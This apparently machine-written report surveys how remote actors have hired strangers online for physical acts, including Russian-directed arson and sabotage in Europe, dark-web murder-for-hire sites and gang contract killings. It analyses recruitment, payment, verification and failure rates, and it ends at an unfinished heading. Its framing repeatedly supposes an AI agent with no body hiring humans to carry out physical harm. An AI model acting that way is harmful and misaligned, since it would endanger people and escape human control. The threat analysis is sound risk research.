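# What fully remote actors have achieved in the physical world through hired humans

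## What counts as acting remotely through hired people?

On the night of 8 May 2024, a timed explosive device started a fire in the IKEA store in Vilnius, Lithuania. The fire was soon out and injured nobody. LRT's *Man sentenced in Lithuania over attack on behalf of Russian intelligence* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a court sentenced the Ukrainian who set the device, aged 17 at the time, to three years and four months in prison, and that prosecutors traced the attack to Russian intelligence.

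Whoever wanted that fire did not have to carry anything into the shop, and spies have long worked this way. The Moscow Times' opinion article *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (2026) describes how Soviet services during the Cold War told agents in hostile countries to buy a particular model of radio and instructed them from afar. Telegram has now replaced the radio. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled many Russian diplomats, along with intelligence officers who could have met agents in person. The services adapted by recruiting ordinary people through messaging apps and paying them by the task. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, likens this arrangement to the gig economy. Drug gangs, fraudsters and terrorist organisers have made similar arrangements.

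An AI system without a body would have to act in the physical world through other people. It can write messages and, if someone gives it access to an account, send money, but it cannot carry a parcel. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that this limit matters less than people assume, because an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, accounts or payments) can hire humans on ordinary labour platforms. Past cases of humans acting remotely are relevant to that argument because they can show what people with only a network connection have got strangers to do, how often they failed, how much local help they needed and what stopped them.

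### The people in a scheme

A *remote principal* is the person, group or AI that wants a physical act done and directs it only through a network connection. The *proxy* is the person who carries out the act. A scheme may also involve a *handler*, who instructs the proxy and checks the work on the principal's behalf, and a *broker*, who supplies recruits, weapons, vehicles, accounts or cash, often from inside the target country. One person can fill several of these roles. In the simplest scheme, the principal is also the handler and there is no broker.

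Europol, the EU's police agency, divides the work in much the same way when it describes *violence-as-a-service*, its term for paying criminal service providers to carry out threats, assaults or killings. Security Management's *Violence-as-a-Service Providers Increasingly Recruit Minors to Carry Out Harmful Acts* lists the agency's four roles. An instigator orders and finances the crime, usually from outside the target's country. A recruiter finds someone willing to commit it, an enabler arranges tools, contacts and money, and a perpetrator carries it out. Europol's instigator is the principal, its perpetrator is the proxy, and its enabler is a broker. The recruiter is also a broker if he only supplies a name, but a handler if he keeps giving orders.

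Splitting up the work makes it harder for police to trace a crime back to the person who ordered it, but it also has a drawback for that person. Europol finds that the people who carry out the violence increasingly know little about the intended victim or the surroundings beforehand, and warns that badly informed, inexperienced attackers are more likely to hurt someone else.

Writers on Russian sabotage often call the proxies *disposable agents*, meaning untrained people whom a foreign state recruits, usually for money, to carry out a task. The label reflects how little the sponsor invests in them, but it can wrongly suggest that each is used only once. Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, studied 145 such people and found that more than a third had taken part in several operations.

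### Six steps

For any act, a remote principal has to find a person, agree on the task with them, equip them, have them do it, check that it was done, and pay them.

Finding someone and agreeing on a task can take very few messages. Participants in a workshop that RUSI helped to convene had posed as recruits on Telegram. The recruiters asked for a copy of a passport or some basic personal details, verified nothing, and then offered a list of tasks to choose from. Some recruitment goes through acquaintances instead, but a principal who has none must rely on strangers. *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), an update to a dataset kept by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague with the think tank GLOBSEC, describes Ukrainian refugees whom a prewar acquaintance contacted from occupied territory, and young people whose friends brought them in.

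A scheme can stop being purely digital when the proxy needs equipment. Someone hired to deface a wall can buy the paint, but explosives may have to be delivered. In a plot to send explosive devices through the parcel company DHL, a courier carried explosives between Lithuania, Germany and Poland. The principal in such a case needs at least two proxies and depends on both turning up.

The act itself is the only step a principal cannot perform remotely, and it depends on the nerve and competence of someone the principal may never have seen. In September 2024, two men travelled from Spain to Lithuania to burn equipment at a company that supplied Ukraine's army, but they could not set it alight.

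The principal then has to check what the proxy did, since a proxy who expects money for a fire has a reason to exaggerate the damage. Telegram channels that ICCT links to Russia offered British residents £100 for videos of vandalism against mosques. The network behind the Lithuanian attempts sent a Cuban citizen to assess the damage. Local news may confirm a spectacular act, but for a quiet one, such as installing a camera or leaving a package, the principal has only the word of the proxy or a second proxy.

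Payment usually comes last, so the proxy risks not being paid. Several of the workshop's participants reported that saboteurs often do not get what they were promised, and the Vilnius arsonist received a used car but not his €10,000. Payment that does arrive can be hard to use. A Canadian teenager who earned about $600 in Bitcoin for reconnaissance in Poland had to travel there from Denmark to turn it into cash. Cheating presumably works best for a principal who will not need that person again. But ICCT found that payments often began with a small sum for a simple task and grew for more serious ones, which only makes sense if the first payment arrives.

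### Three degrees of remoteness

"Remote" covers very different amounts of help on the ground, so it is useful to separate three degrees.

A scheme is *fully remote* when the principal has no trusted person on the ground and recruits a stranger through a channel by promising money. The offers to British residents come close to this. Anyone who read the channel could accept one, and its operators posed as right-wing extremists, so whoever responded did not know who was paying.

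A scheme is *brokered* when the principal stays away but local middlemen do part of the work. Most of what Europol calls violence-as-a-service is brokered, because the recruiter and the enabler supply what the instigator cannot. The Vilnius arson was also brokered. Euronews (2025) reported that the attacker and another person agreed to the job at a secret meeting in Poland, so someone on the sponsor's side was there in person.

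A scheme is *staffed* when an organisation directs it from elsewhere but keeps its own employees and guards on site. The best-known example is the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, where the organisers may be abroad but their guards confine the workers who defraud people online.

The degrees matter because a result at one provides little evidence about the next. A staffed organisation running a building for years does not show that a stranger with a Telegram account could do the same. The brokered degree is the hardest to interpret because brokers differ. Some work for anyone who pays, and a fully remote principal could in theory hire one online as just another proxy. Others work for a principal because they know the organisation, fear it or have served it before, and would not do so for money alone.

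States also have assets beyond the messages they send to the people they hire. In November 2025 three Ukrainians blew up a stretch of railway track in eastern Poland and went straight back to Belarus, where Polish police could not follow. One of them reportedly had a long-standing relationship with Russian intelligence. Their orders may well have come by phone, but the scheme also included refuge in Belarus and that existing relationship.

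### Why proxies do it

A proxy may act for money, for a cause, under threat, or because they were deceived. Paid proxies are the closest match for the question about AI, since a principal needs only money to recruit them. Financial gain was also the most important motive in the European sabotage cases, according to ICCT's dataset of 172 perpetrators. About 95 percent of them were ordinary citizens with no formal tie to Russian intelligence.

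Ideological proxies already have a motive before they are recruited. ICCT identified a clear pro-Kremlin stance in 26 of the 172. All but one knew they were working for Russian intelligence, and some had approached the Russian services themselves. Most still accepted money, often several thousand euros, arguably because they were ready to attempt more ambitious attacks. They are a useful comparison because they show what a principal can achieve remotely when recruits are already willing to take great risks, which is more than a principal who has to hire strangers should expect.

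To coerce a proxy, the principal needs a threat that the victim believes. In a compound, guards can supply that threat. Europol describes extremist groups that groom children online and then coerce them into violence and abuse. Such cases show how far people will go under pressure, which is different from what they will do for a fee.

An *unwitting proxy* does not know what the task is really for. A principal who can keep proxies unaware can recruit from a far larger pool than people willing to commit crimes. English criminal law has long recognized such proxies. Krook cites the old case of Saunders and Archer, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she unknowingly gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder even though he had not handed the child the apple. The wife was not convicted because she was what the law calls an "innocent agent".

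Real cases mix these motives. After one paid arsonist failed, Russian handlers posted a bounty for the same house in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived there. Anyone who took the offer would have been paid, ideologically motivated and deceived.

### How the evidence misleads

The hired proxies in these schemes are much better documented than the people who direct them, because nearly everything known comes from police, prosecutors and journalists who follow trials, and these sources mostly see the proxies who got caught. Efforts to trace the people above them also tend to start with those arrests. According to RUSI, authorities usually identify a handler's payment channels only after an arrest. Investigators sometimes arrest suspects higher up. The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco*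 (2026) reported that in August and September 2026, police in the three countries arrested five people suspected of organising or recruiting for serious violence.

Many more incidents happen than anyone can attribute. ICCT counts 151 incidents in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026 that it can confidently trace to Russia, 15 of them in Germany. In 2025 alone, German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts, and they rarely identified the perpetrators. Some of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, or may not have been sabotage at all, so the true figure could lie almost anywhere between the two counts. Cases also surface late. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in its latest update, 29 dated from before the second half of 2025, most of them from 2024. A fall in the most recent months may therefore only mean that the trials have not started.

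Failed approaches are even rarer in the record. A person who ignores an offer on Telegram leaves no court file, and neither does one who takes an advance and disappears. Because refusals are missing, the share of approaches that lead to an act will look too high. The share of proxies who are arrested will also look too high, because those whom nobody identified are missing from the count. A dataset of known incidents cannot correct either figure.

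The Moscow Times article draws a more worrying conclusion from the same bias. It argues that analysts who study only the amateurs who get caught will overlook recruits who are quietly moving on to harder tasks. It cites the precedent of Masaji Shii, who made such a move in the early 1950s. Soviet services had recruited him as a Japanese prisoner of war, and he later became a linguist for US Army counterintelligence. The article gives no evidence of how many such agents exist today. Schuurman's finding on reuse lends the argument some support, but it concerns agents whom the police caught after several jobs, not agents who remain undetected.

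NATO's eastern members also attribute incidents to Russia more often, faster and more explicitly than many Western European governments do, according to RUSI. Poland has by far the most cases in ICCT's data, with 31, and ICCT takes the geographic pattern as a sign that Russia picks its targets by their support for Ukraine. That is plausible, and differences in governments' readiness to blame Russia would not alone explain why France comes second, with 20. But some of Poland's lead may arise because Polish officials attribute a suspicious fire to Russia when officials elsewhere might record it as ordinary arson. RUSI's *Instrumentalised Migration and Russia's 'Disposable Agents'* describes this problem across Europe, where police file a warehouse fire under arson and the surveillance of a base under espionage, and nobody recognises them as parts of one campaign. A government that expects Russian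 sabotage may also make the opposite mistake and blame Russia for an unrelated fire.

Even where the facts are clear, it can be hard to say whether a scheme worked. Participants in RUSI's workshop stressed that a failed attack can still serve its sponsor by spreading fear, using up police time and showing how quickly the authorities respond. This is plainly right for some acts. When two Moldovans painted Stars of David around Paris for a foreign handler, the paint did little harm, but more than a thousand Russian-linked bots then spread the pictures online. Applied as a general rule, though, this reasoning counts every failure as a success, and it rests on what Western analysts infer about Moscow's aims. Public fear is not enough for a sponsor who needs a particular building burned or a particular package delivered, and some sponsors evidently did care about the physical result. Two different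 pairs of men made attempts on the Lithuanian company in the same month, and the network sent someone to look at the damage.

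## Can strangers be recruited online to commit sabotage?

After Europe expelled many of their officers, the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and the FSB, its security service, needed other people to find recruits. Russia gave much of the job to former recruiters for the mercenary group Wagner, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Financial Times. These recruiters had previously signed up fighters in poor Russian regions and now looked for people in Europe who were short of money.

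European officials told the newspaper that these recruiters were crude but effective. But OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) quotes Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, as saying that Russia had turned to criminals because it could not use its own people, and that Western services usually caught those recruits.

OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, also tested online recruitment by posing as a potential recruit, working with partner newsrooms. In July 2024 a reporter claiming to be a 26-year-old Estonian land surveyor contacted a Telegram account called Privet Bot. The pro-Wagner channel Grey Zone had advertised the account to its roughly 550,000 subscribers at least eight times in a year. Despite the name, a person seemed to be writing the replies. He asked for proof of identity, did not object to a fake, and soon offered money for burning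 military vehicles and for murder. But he knew very little about Estonia. When the reporter asked for the address of a fuel depot, the recruiter told him to find one himself.

According to the indictment described in *The case of "Ukrzaliznytsia" infrastructure piles*, from the Prosecutor General's Office of Ukraine, a 24-year-old accepted an offer on Telegram in July 2025 to burn a railway relay cabinet. He picked the cabinet, sent the customer a video of it for approval and brought in an older acquaintance to help. The fire caused losses of almost 1 million hryvnias, or about $24,000. The customer did not need to know anything about that stretch of railway, because the 24-year-old supplied the local knowledge.

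### What the datasets count

Several organisations count Russian operations in Europe, and their totals differ partly because they count different things. ICCT's 151 incidents include foiled plots and propaganda stunts as well as fires and explosions. For example, a group of 11 Serbians poured green paint over Jewish sites in and around Paris and left pigs' heads outside mosques. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, counts only arson and serious sabotage. RUSI cites its figures of two incidents in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. The Associated Press counts the broadest range of incidents, including cyberattacks and the theft of defence technology, and its total was around 200 by September 2026 (Moulson, 2026, *Germany blames Russia for attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport*).

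The CSIS series is probably the best evidence that the campaign grew, because a large fire is less likely to go unnoticed than a sticker on a monument. Some of the increase may still reflect closer attention, since few investigators in 2022 would have suspected that a warehouse fire had been arranged over Telegram. Polish figures have the same problem. Polskie Radio reports that the Internal Security Agency (ABW) opened 69 espionage investigations in 2024 and 2025, as many as from 1991 to 2023. That total also includes work for Belarusian and Chinese intelligence, and it depends on how many officers Poland assigns to espionage.

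Schuurman studied 145 agents who took part in sabotage, arson and other disruptive acts between 2022 and 2025. He used statistics to describe them and social network analysis to map their connections. Most were men, typically in their mid-thirties, and Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians were heavily overrepresented.

That makes the typical recruit much older than the teenagers who feature in many news stories. ICCT also found few young recruits, with only 25 of the 172 perpetrators it studied aged 21 or younger. The largest group were people with roots in a former Soviet state who had settled elsewhere in Europe. They were mostly in their thirties to fifties, and were often unemployed, in debt or in manual jobs. Forty-four of the 172 had a criminal record. Criminals are clearly easier to recruit than other people, but ICCT found no record for the other three-quarters, so recruiters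 did not rely only on criminals.

### From a warehouse fire to a railway bomb

The clearest example of a fully remote attack is the petrol fire at a warehouse in Leyton, east London, on 20 March 2024. The warehouse held humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment for Ukraine. According to the sentencing remarks, *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025), the job came from a Wagner account on Telegram. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer in Leicestershire, had joined a Wagner channel in June 2023 and got to know two accounts there, one of them Privet Bot. He offered the job to Jake Reeves, a contact in south London. Reeves passed it to a friend, Nii Mensah, who recruited two more men, one of whom found a driver through his mother. Mensah streamed the fire live to Earl.

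Sixty firefighters with eight engines fought the fire, and the judge put the overall cost at about £1.3 million. Nobody was hurt, although there were flats five metres from the warehouse wall. "Physically no borders were crossed," the judge said, and no Russian national had risked capture.

Wagner had no one in the country, but it found Earl online and hired him as a local middleman. He then did the rest of the hiring. Everyone below him came through ordinary acquaintances, so to the arsonists this looked like a brokered crime.

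How far that generalises depends on why Earl agreed. ICCT uses his group as an example of pro-Kremlin believers who approached the Russian services themselves. If that is right, a principal without a political cause could not have hired him. The judge found instead that his main motive was greed, that his approval of Russia's war may have been role play, and that he did not mind whom he worked for. Her view seems better grounded, since she heard the evidence at length and had his messages and psychiatric reports. Even on her account, Wagner was lucky that Earl approached it and already knew people who would break the law.

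The scheme lasted three more weeks. Wagner's accounts drew Earl's attention to a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair that belonged to a Russian dissident, and Earl and Reeves discussed burning or bombing them and kidnapping the owner. Police arrested Earl on 10 April. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed* credits the arrests with preventing the Mayfair attacks. It also reports that a fire at another of the company's warehouses, in Madrid, brought in counter-terrorism detectives and helped police recognise that the London fire was part of something larger.

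Another London case had an even shorter chain. In May 2025 Roman Lavrynovych, a 21-year-old Ukrainian builder, set three fires in five days. He burned a car that Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had once owned, and started fires at a property where Starmer used to live and at the Starmer family's house in Kentish Town. According to an analysis of the trial in The Moscow Times, a Russian-speaking handler called "El Money" had worked up to the arson over several months, beginning with posters and graffiti. The damage was limited and nobody was injured, though Starmer's niece was asleep above the entrance to the house. The day after the last fire, El Money warned Lavrynovych that he was in danger. Police arrested Lavrynovych within hours, and a court later sentenced him to seven years.

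The trial never established who El Money was. BBC (2026) traced the campaign to the Russian state, but British counter-terrorism police said there was no evidence of a state threat, according to Newswav's *Ministers urged to open inquiry into Russian interference in UK politics*. The disagreement matters more for Britain's response to Russia than for judging the method. Either way, the handler's known tools for getting someone to set fire to the prime minister's front door were a messaging app and some cryptocurrency.

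The arson at IKEA in Vilnius needed more help. A Lithuanian prosecutor quoted by ANSA (2025) said that the organisers in Russia had worked through a series of intermediaries, so the secret meeting in Poland was only part of a longer chain. Somebody also had to supply the explosives. Polskie Radio's *Lithuania sentences teenager for Ikea arson linked to Russian intelligence* (2025) reports that the teenage arsonist allegedly collected more explosives and detonators a few days after the fire, for use against other shopping centres. Police caught him while he was planning an attack in Riga. UNN's *Ukrainian faces 4 years in prison for setting fire to Ikea* reports that the damage in Vilnius came to €485,000, although only one device went off and the fire was soon out.

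The parcel plot of summer 2024 was more elaborate, a brokered operation in which different people had to obtain, move and post the devices. Packages sent from Lithuania went off at DHL facilities in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham. The one in Leipzig set fire to a freight container before anyone could load it onto a cargo plane. RUSI reports that a joint European team investigated 15 people over the plot, which also used the delivery company DPD. The plot led cargo operators and aviation authorities to change their security procedures.

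The attack on the Warsaw–Lublin railway in November 2025 was the least remote of these cases. An explosive device destroyed a piece of track near Mika, and the attackers damaged overhead power lines further along the route. One train narrowly missed the broken track, and nobody was hurt. Ukrinform's *Polish prosecutors charge two Ukrainian citizens with railway sabotage* names two Ukrainians as the direct perpetrators, while Polskie Radio reports that prosecutors charged a third man, whom police had detained in Poland, with helping to survey locations. According to Newsday, Polish authorities said that the two Ukrainians had long worked with Russian intelligence and that one had earlier taken part in a failed bombing of a factory in Ukraine, experience that strangers answering an advert would not have had.

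Across these cases, more difficult devices involved more local organisation. Petrol and a lighter needed only willing people, while timed explosives needed suppliers and couriers, and the railway bomb went to men with a record. An attempted attack at Leipzig/Halle airport in August 2026 fits this pattern. Someone left a drone carrying explosives near a Ukrainian cargo plane, and the authorities defused it. Germany's interior minister said the device showed a high degree of technical expertise but that the people sent to use it appeared to be "low-level" agents. Euromaidan Press' *Germany will close Russia’s Bonn consulate after attributing Leipzig Airport drone attack* reports that the suspected coordinator travelled to Germany and left two days before the attack, so the sponsor apparently did not trust the agents to manage alone. A handful of cases cannot establish a rule, but the pattern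 makes sense because an untrained person can buy petrol anywhere.

### What the proxies were promised and what they got

Participants in RUSI's workshop described offers ranging from a few dollars for graffiti to as much as $10,000 for murder. The BBC's *Dealer waged 'sustained terror campaign' for Russia in UK* gives the fee Earl was supposed to earn for the warehouse and another he discussed for a fire in the Czech Republic.

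| Task | Offer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti | A few dollars | RUSI |
| Burning a railway relay cabinet in Ukraine | $100 | Prosecutor General's Office of Ukraine |
| Installing a camera | About $400 | RUSI |
| Spray-painting a car in London | £500 | The Moscow Times |
| Burning Starmer's former car | £2,000 | The Moscow Times |
| Burning the Leyton warehouse | £9,000 to Earl | BBC |
| Attacking shopping centres in Lithuania and Latvia | €10,000 and a BMW | Euronews |
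| Burning a warehouse in the Czech Republic (discussed only) | £35,000 | BBC |
| Murder | Up to $10,000 | RUSI |

The listed prices do not rise consistently with the seriousness of the crime, and there are good reasons to distrust the highest ones. Privet Bot quoted $10,000 a head to a fictitious Estonian, so the recruiter never had to pay. The Czech figure comes from Earl, whom the judge described as prone to exaggeration. Prices also vary by place. One of RUSI's participants said that Ukrainians are often offered about a tenth of what recruits in Western Europe get, which would help explain a price of $100 for a railway fire. ICCT found that most of those who travelled to another country for a job received only a few hundred euros.

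These sums are small compared with the damage. The Leyton fire caused losses more than 140 times the fee Earl would have received if Wagner had paid him in full.

RUSI treats the frequent failure to pay as a sign that the sponsors regard their recruits as expendable, but some cases look more like ordinary disputes over terms. The Vilnius arsonist never got his €10,000, but The Insider's *Lithuania convicts 18-year old Ukrainian for IKEA arson ordered by Russian intelligence* reports that the money was for a whole series of attacks in three countries. Police stopped him before he could finish them. Earl's handlers paid him less because he had gone ahead without their final approval, and the judge added that they were unhappy with how clumsily his men had done it.

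Middlemen were another reason that money went missing. Mensah told a probation officer that Reeves had offered him £20,000, more than twice what Earl was due for the fire. There is no evidence that Mensah received it, and it is hard to see where it could have come from. Yet he and Reeves spent weeks chasing their money and were willing to consider another job in the meantime, which suggests that a principal who fails to pay does not lose all his proxies at once.

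### Are they disposable, and how remote were they?

Many of these recruits do not fit the term "disposable agent", which suggests a loner who does one job and ends up in prison. ICCT found that roughly 90 percent of the perpetrators it studied acted with at least one other person, often in a larger group. About half did not live in the country they attacked and travelled there for the job. Over a third of Schuurman's agents took part in several operations, and more than a quarter worked in several countries. Schuurman seems to have had doubts about the label. He called an early version of his study, which covered 127 people, *Russia's disposable agents*, but called the finished article *Russia's low-level agents*.

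Kevin Riehle, who objects to the term in an opinion article in The Moscow Times, argues that Soviet services always recruited low-level agents in the hope that some would develop into good ones, and that letting them get caught wastes effort and alerts the other side. El Money's behaviour supports this argument. After the last fire, he told Lavrynovych to leave London, lie low and get back in touch a week later. He would have had no reason to arrange another conversation if he thought of his proxy as used up.

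Still, the sponsors accept losses that no service would accept among its own officers. Earl's handlers did nothing, as far as the court heard, to help him or his men. Handlers probably want to keep good recruits but lose little when they can't. "Low-level" therefore describes these recruits better than "disposable", although police warnings and news reports now use "disposable" so often that the term is unlikely to disappear.

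Working in a group is compatible with fully remote direction because a recruit can bring friends, as happened in Leyton. The recruiter in the OCCRP experiment complained that his Estonian recruit was on his own. It is less clear whether recruits who travelled were directed entirely remotely. A handler can send someone to another country by message, and many went for a few hundred euros. But some travellers had help that a stranger wouldn't get through a Telegram channel. The Serbians who left the pigs' heads had reportedly trained for their missions at home, under an organiser who is still at large.

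ICCT does not report how many of its 172 perpetrators dealt with their handlers only online. Its descriptions suggest that a good number did not start as strangers, since friends or prewar acquaintances recruited some of them and several operations began in prisons. Schuurman's network analysis also suggests a role for brokers. He found that intelligence officers mostly worked through handlers and intermediaries in hierarchical, compartmentalized networks. The officers were sometimes careless, and some of their links to agents became visible.

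Handlers and intermediaries can also work from outside the target country. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia. By Night, He Recruited Saboteurs* describes a Cuban-born dance teacher living in Russia who recruited at least a dozen agents for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024. An intermediary like him gives a service access to a new language community without risking arrest in Europe himself. Overall, the fully remote scheme seems to be a real but minority form of the Russian campaign, most common for arson, vandalism and photography.

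Iran's recruitment of Israelis is a useful comparison because Iran has no embassy in Israel and its officers cannot easily meet anyone there. In Scandinavia, by contrast, Iran has been able to use Swedish gangs. Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, reported that it had uncovered 13 serious cases in 2024 and that prosecutors had charged 27 Israelis. In one case, announced that October, a handler contacted a man from Ramat Gan through social media and paid him a total of just over $5,000 to spray graffiti and set cars on fire. The man also agreed to kill someone and started looking for weapons, but was arrested before he could try. Like Lavrynovych, he completed small jobs but was willing to do much more than he managed to carry out. Shin Bet's figures, like the European datasets, cover only the people who were caught.

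### Is a failed attack still worth the money?

Indrek Kannik, who directs the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia, told OCCRP that recruiting saboteurs en masse through social media was "trash fishing", meaning that very few approaches work but each one costs next to nothing. Officials cited by the Financial Times also described a low yield, saying that more of the plots involving Russia's amateurs had been thwarted than carried out.

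In the same article, Marta Tuul, a spokeswoman for Estonia's security service, argued instead that the amount of property burned is the wrong measure, because it is enough for people to panic and doubt that the state is working. RUSI's participants made the same argument about failed attacks. The terms on which handlers paid their recruits are one way to check this, because they show what the handlers were paying for.

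Tuul's argument holds for some operations and fails for others, even within what may be a single campaign. El Money wanted publicity, so a scorched doorway was enough if it made the news. After one of the fires he complained that there was not a single article about it, and he promised payment once a report appeared. Earl's handlers, however, wanted destruction, and they objected to the quality of the Leyton fire although it had caused more than £1 million of damage and made the news within hours. Earl also told a man he was trying to recruit for an arson in Mayfair that he would get at most a quarter of the fee unless the building burned down completely.

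The estimate of "next to nothing" also leaves out the diplomatic consequences for a state that is blamed. Poland closed the last Russian consulate on its territory after the railway attack. Germany closed the Russian consulate in Bonn after the drone at Leipzig and moved to end the contract for the Russian cultural centre in Berlin. Russia denies involvement in the Leipzig plot, and in May 2026 Vladimir Putin challenged the Associated Press to name one proven fact about a sabotage campaign, but the denials have not prevented these penalties. An anonymous criminal or an untraced AI agent would have no consulate to lose, so Kannik's estimate would be closer to complete for them.

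An ABW assessment from May 2026 found that Russia was moving away from low-cost, one-time recruits and towards more professional operations that draw on organised crime, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Russia would have little reason to make that change if failed attacks served it almost as well as successful ones. It may also be responding to arrests and public warnings that have made amateurs harder to use. The shift is not complete, since three months later the people left to carry out the Leipzig plot were again low-level agents, in the German minister's account.

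## Can killings and assaults be ordered online?

The criminals Russia is now turning to already sell violence, partly online. Anonymous websites on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through software that hides who and where they are, also appear to sell it. They offer to kill anyone for a fee in Bitcoin, but nobody has traced a killing to them. Gangs recruit attackers in chat groups on Telegram, Signal and Snapchat, where they offer a fee and wait for someone, often a teenager, to accept. Investigators link one of these gangs to about 35 killings.

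### Websites that sell murders

*An Assessment of Hitmen and Contracted Violence Providers Operating Online* (Roddy and Holt, 2020) was the first systematic study of online advertisements for hired violence. Between August 2018 and September 2019, Roddy and Holt collected 24 sites that openly offered killings or other violence, 20 of them on the dark web, and coded the text and images by hand. Eleven advertisers claimed a military background, and seven claimed ties to the mafia or other criminals. Most also offered lesser violence. The average listed price was about $2,300 for a beating and about $3,700 for burning a car or house.

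The terms heavily favoured the seller. Eighteen of the 24 wanted money upfront, only five promised proof that the job was done, and only three mentioned refunds. Nine offered escrow, where the payment is held until both sides are satisfied. One of them compared it to a safe with two keys, one for the customer and one for the site. But the site ran the escrow itself, so the customer had to trust it not to take the money without their agreement.

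Roddy and Holt doubted that all the advertisements were fake, because sellers put effort into looking legitimate. They suggested that buyers might be paying a premium for anonymity. The cheapest class of killing averaged about $23,300 online, compared with roughly $11,000 to $18,000 offline in earlier research. This is weak evidence for a premium, because the average is based on only seven prices, ranging from $5,000 to $77,000, and the median was $12,500, which is within the offline range. Fraudsters would also try to look legitimate, and Roddy and Holt acknowledge that some sellers may simply have wanted to get as much money as possible from naive customers.

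Leaked data from a site called Besa Mafia show much more clearly what happened after a customer paid. In 2016 a hacker published details of 250 accounts, 38 orders and more than 2,000 messages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hacker leaks data from darknet hitman website* (2016), which still treated the site as an Albanian mafia business. Chris Monteiro, a London systems administrator, broke into Besa Mafia and a few other sites. He found information about 283 people who had paid, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. He also found an email in which the operator asked a contractor for videos to make the site look real, "but WITHOUT killing anyone".

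The same report, from 2020, found that researchers and police knew of no murder attributable to a site of this kind. The lack of a known case is stronger evidence here than usual, because the operators' leaked private messages were about faking murders. It would normally prove little, since a successful contract killing might never come to light.

Besa Mafia's operators continued under other names, including Camorra Hitman, and typically charged $5,000 to $20,000. Romanian police eventually arrested five men at the request of the United States. Vice reports that the Romanian authorities estimated the damage at about €500,000.

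The customers were often more dangerous than the people they paid. Stephen Allwine, from Minnesota, sent Besa Mafia about $6,000 in Bitcoin to have his wife, Amy, killed. When nobody came, he killed her himself. According to The Hustle's *Inside the dark web's online murder-for-hire scams*, Monteiro came across Allwine's pseudonym, Dogdaygod, which led police to evidence linking him to her death. Vice reports that other people on the site's list were also killed by whoever had ordered their murder.

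Police were slow to treat the orders as a warning. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Feds* (2020) describes the arrest, four years after the leak, of John Musbach, a New Jersey man accused of trying to hire someone to kill a 14-year-old with whom he had traded explicit photos. The journalist Carl Miller and his team later gave police 175 orders from one of the fake sites, and Fox News reports that these led to 32 convictions. Nearly all the people imprisoned in connection with the sites were buyers.

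### A murder that did come through the dark web

In October 2018 a gunman killed Yevgenia Shishkina, a Russian police investigator, in a suburb of Moscow. Meduza's *‘I'm making this bitch's life hell’* (2019), which summarises an investigation by the BBC's Russian service, names Yaroslav Sumbayev, a hacker in one of her cases, as the man who allegedly ordered the killing. He was living in Georgia on a false passport. According to the BBC, he ran Los Zetas, a drug shop on the dark web marketplace Hydra that made more than 250,000 transactions in less than two years. Sumbayev denied any role in the murder, and Russia had not charged him with it when Meduza published its summary.

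According to the case against the two teenagers accused of the killing, the customer offered a million rubles, then about $15,600, to a 17-year-old who worked as one of the shop's coordinators. The 17-year-old brought in a friend, a 19-year-old student from St Petersburg. The student travelled to Moscow by shared car and collected a pistol from a hiding place whose location he had received online. Shishkina saw the gun and knocked him down, and he shot her from the ground. Police found him through the taxis he had ordered to and from the scene.

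If this account is right, a man in another country had a police officer killed without meeting anyone involved. However, the person he approached already worked for his business, and someone near Moscow had to hide a pistol. The New York Times report calls this, by most accounts, the first assassination successfully commissioned on the dark web. The man did communicate that way, but he relied on an existing organisation rather than an advertisement that anyone could answer.

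### Contracts in chat groups

A gang case is equally well documented. In March 2025 Johannes Natland, a Norwegian who had just turned 18, saw a message in which the Foxtrot network asked whether anyone was up for "murder for money". Foxtrot is a Swedish crime group that smuggles drugs and, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Teen ‘hitman’ guilty of UK murder plot*, advertises violent jobs in group chats. It often uses very young people who have no direct link to it. The fee was €25,000, well over twice the highest price for murder that RUSI's participants had seen in Russian offers.

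A 17-year-old in Norway who called himself "Generalen" recruited a Norwegian man who was later convicted of conspiracy to commit murder in the UK. A handler with the username Agent 47 then told the man which flight to take. British border officials stopped him at Manchester Airport and told him to come back for the next flight home, but he took a taxi to Huddersfield instead. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Norwegian man convicted of conspiracy to commit murder in UK* (2026) reports that he received maps, pictures and videos of the place in the woods where two guns were hidden. He also picked up £2,000 in cash, and Agent 47 directed him to a stolen car with false plates.

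Armed police arrested Natland in his hotel room early on 19 March, two days after he landed. In October 2026 a judge sentenced him to 20 years' detention. Nobody has identified Agent 47 or the intended victim, and Natland never learned whom he was supposed to shoot (The Jerusalem Post, *Johannes Natland jailed for 20 years for Iran-linked murder plot in UK*).

Within days of recruiting an untrained teenager, the gang had moved him across the North Sea, armed him and put him close to a killing. From his side, it was all arranged through messages, but the gang had plenty of local help. *Norwegian teenager found guilty of flying to UK to carry out hit* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the court heard of a fixer in Britain who directed Natland to the cash and the guns. Agent 47 may have been that fixer, or may have passed on directions from elsewhere. In either case, somebody had stolen a car and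 hidden two guns before Natland arrived, so the scheme was brokered.

### What the GRIMM taskforce found

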